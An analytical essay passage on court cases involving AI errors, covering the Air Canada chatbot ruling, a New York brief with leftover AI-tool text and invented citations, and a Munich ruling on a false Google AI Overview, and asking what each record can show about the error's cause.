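The Air Canada decision doesn't include Moffatt's exact question. The airline told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place more than two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot may have used a fixed script that an employee had written incorrectly or failed to update. If so, the error in the best-known ruling on AI hallucination wasn't a hallucination, and no change to a prompt would have prevented it. The tribunal's reasoning would still apply, because it didn't depend on whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page.

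Court filings occasionally contain text left over from an exchange with an AI tool. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes a New York case in which a brief included a line that began "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text" and mentioned "missing ideas added to lists". Somebody had evidently asked an AI tool to tidy a draft, and the tool may have interpreted the request as allowing additions. The court later sanctioned the same party for filings that cited nonexistent cases, but the leftover line doesn't show which request produced them. In experiments, asking a model for citations makes invented ones more likely, but a brief needs citations however the lawyer words the request.

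The Munich ruling has the clearest record of both the prompt and what appeared on screen. The search paired a company's name with "scam", much like the leading questions that cause models to accept a false premise. Google's answer had an AI label, links beside its sections and a menu with more information about the source. It still contained false claims, but the case can't show whether readers believed them, because the publishers didn't have to prove that anyone had.

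The case also can't show which change would have prevented the error. By the time of the ruling, the same kind of search produced a different overview, which included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. Google attributed the change to a revision through machine learning. A correct answer was therefore possible, but someone would have had to run both searches in January to find out whether a neutral search term would have produced one then.
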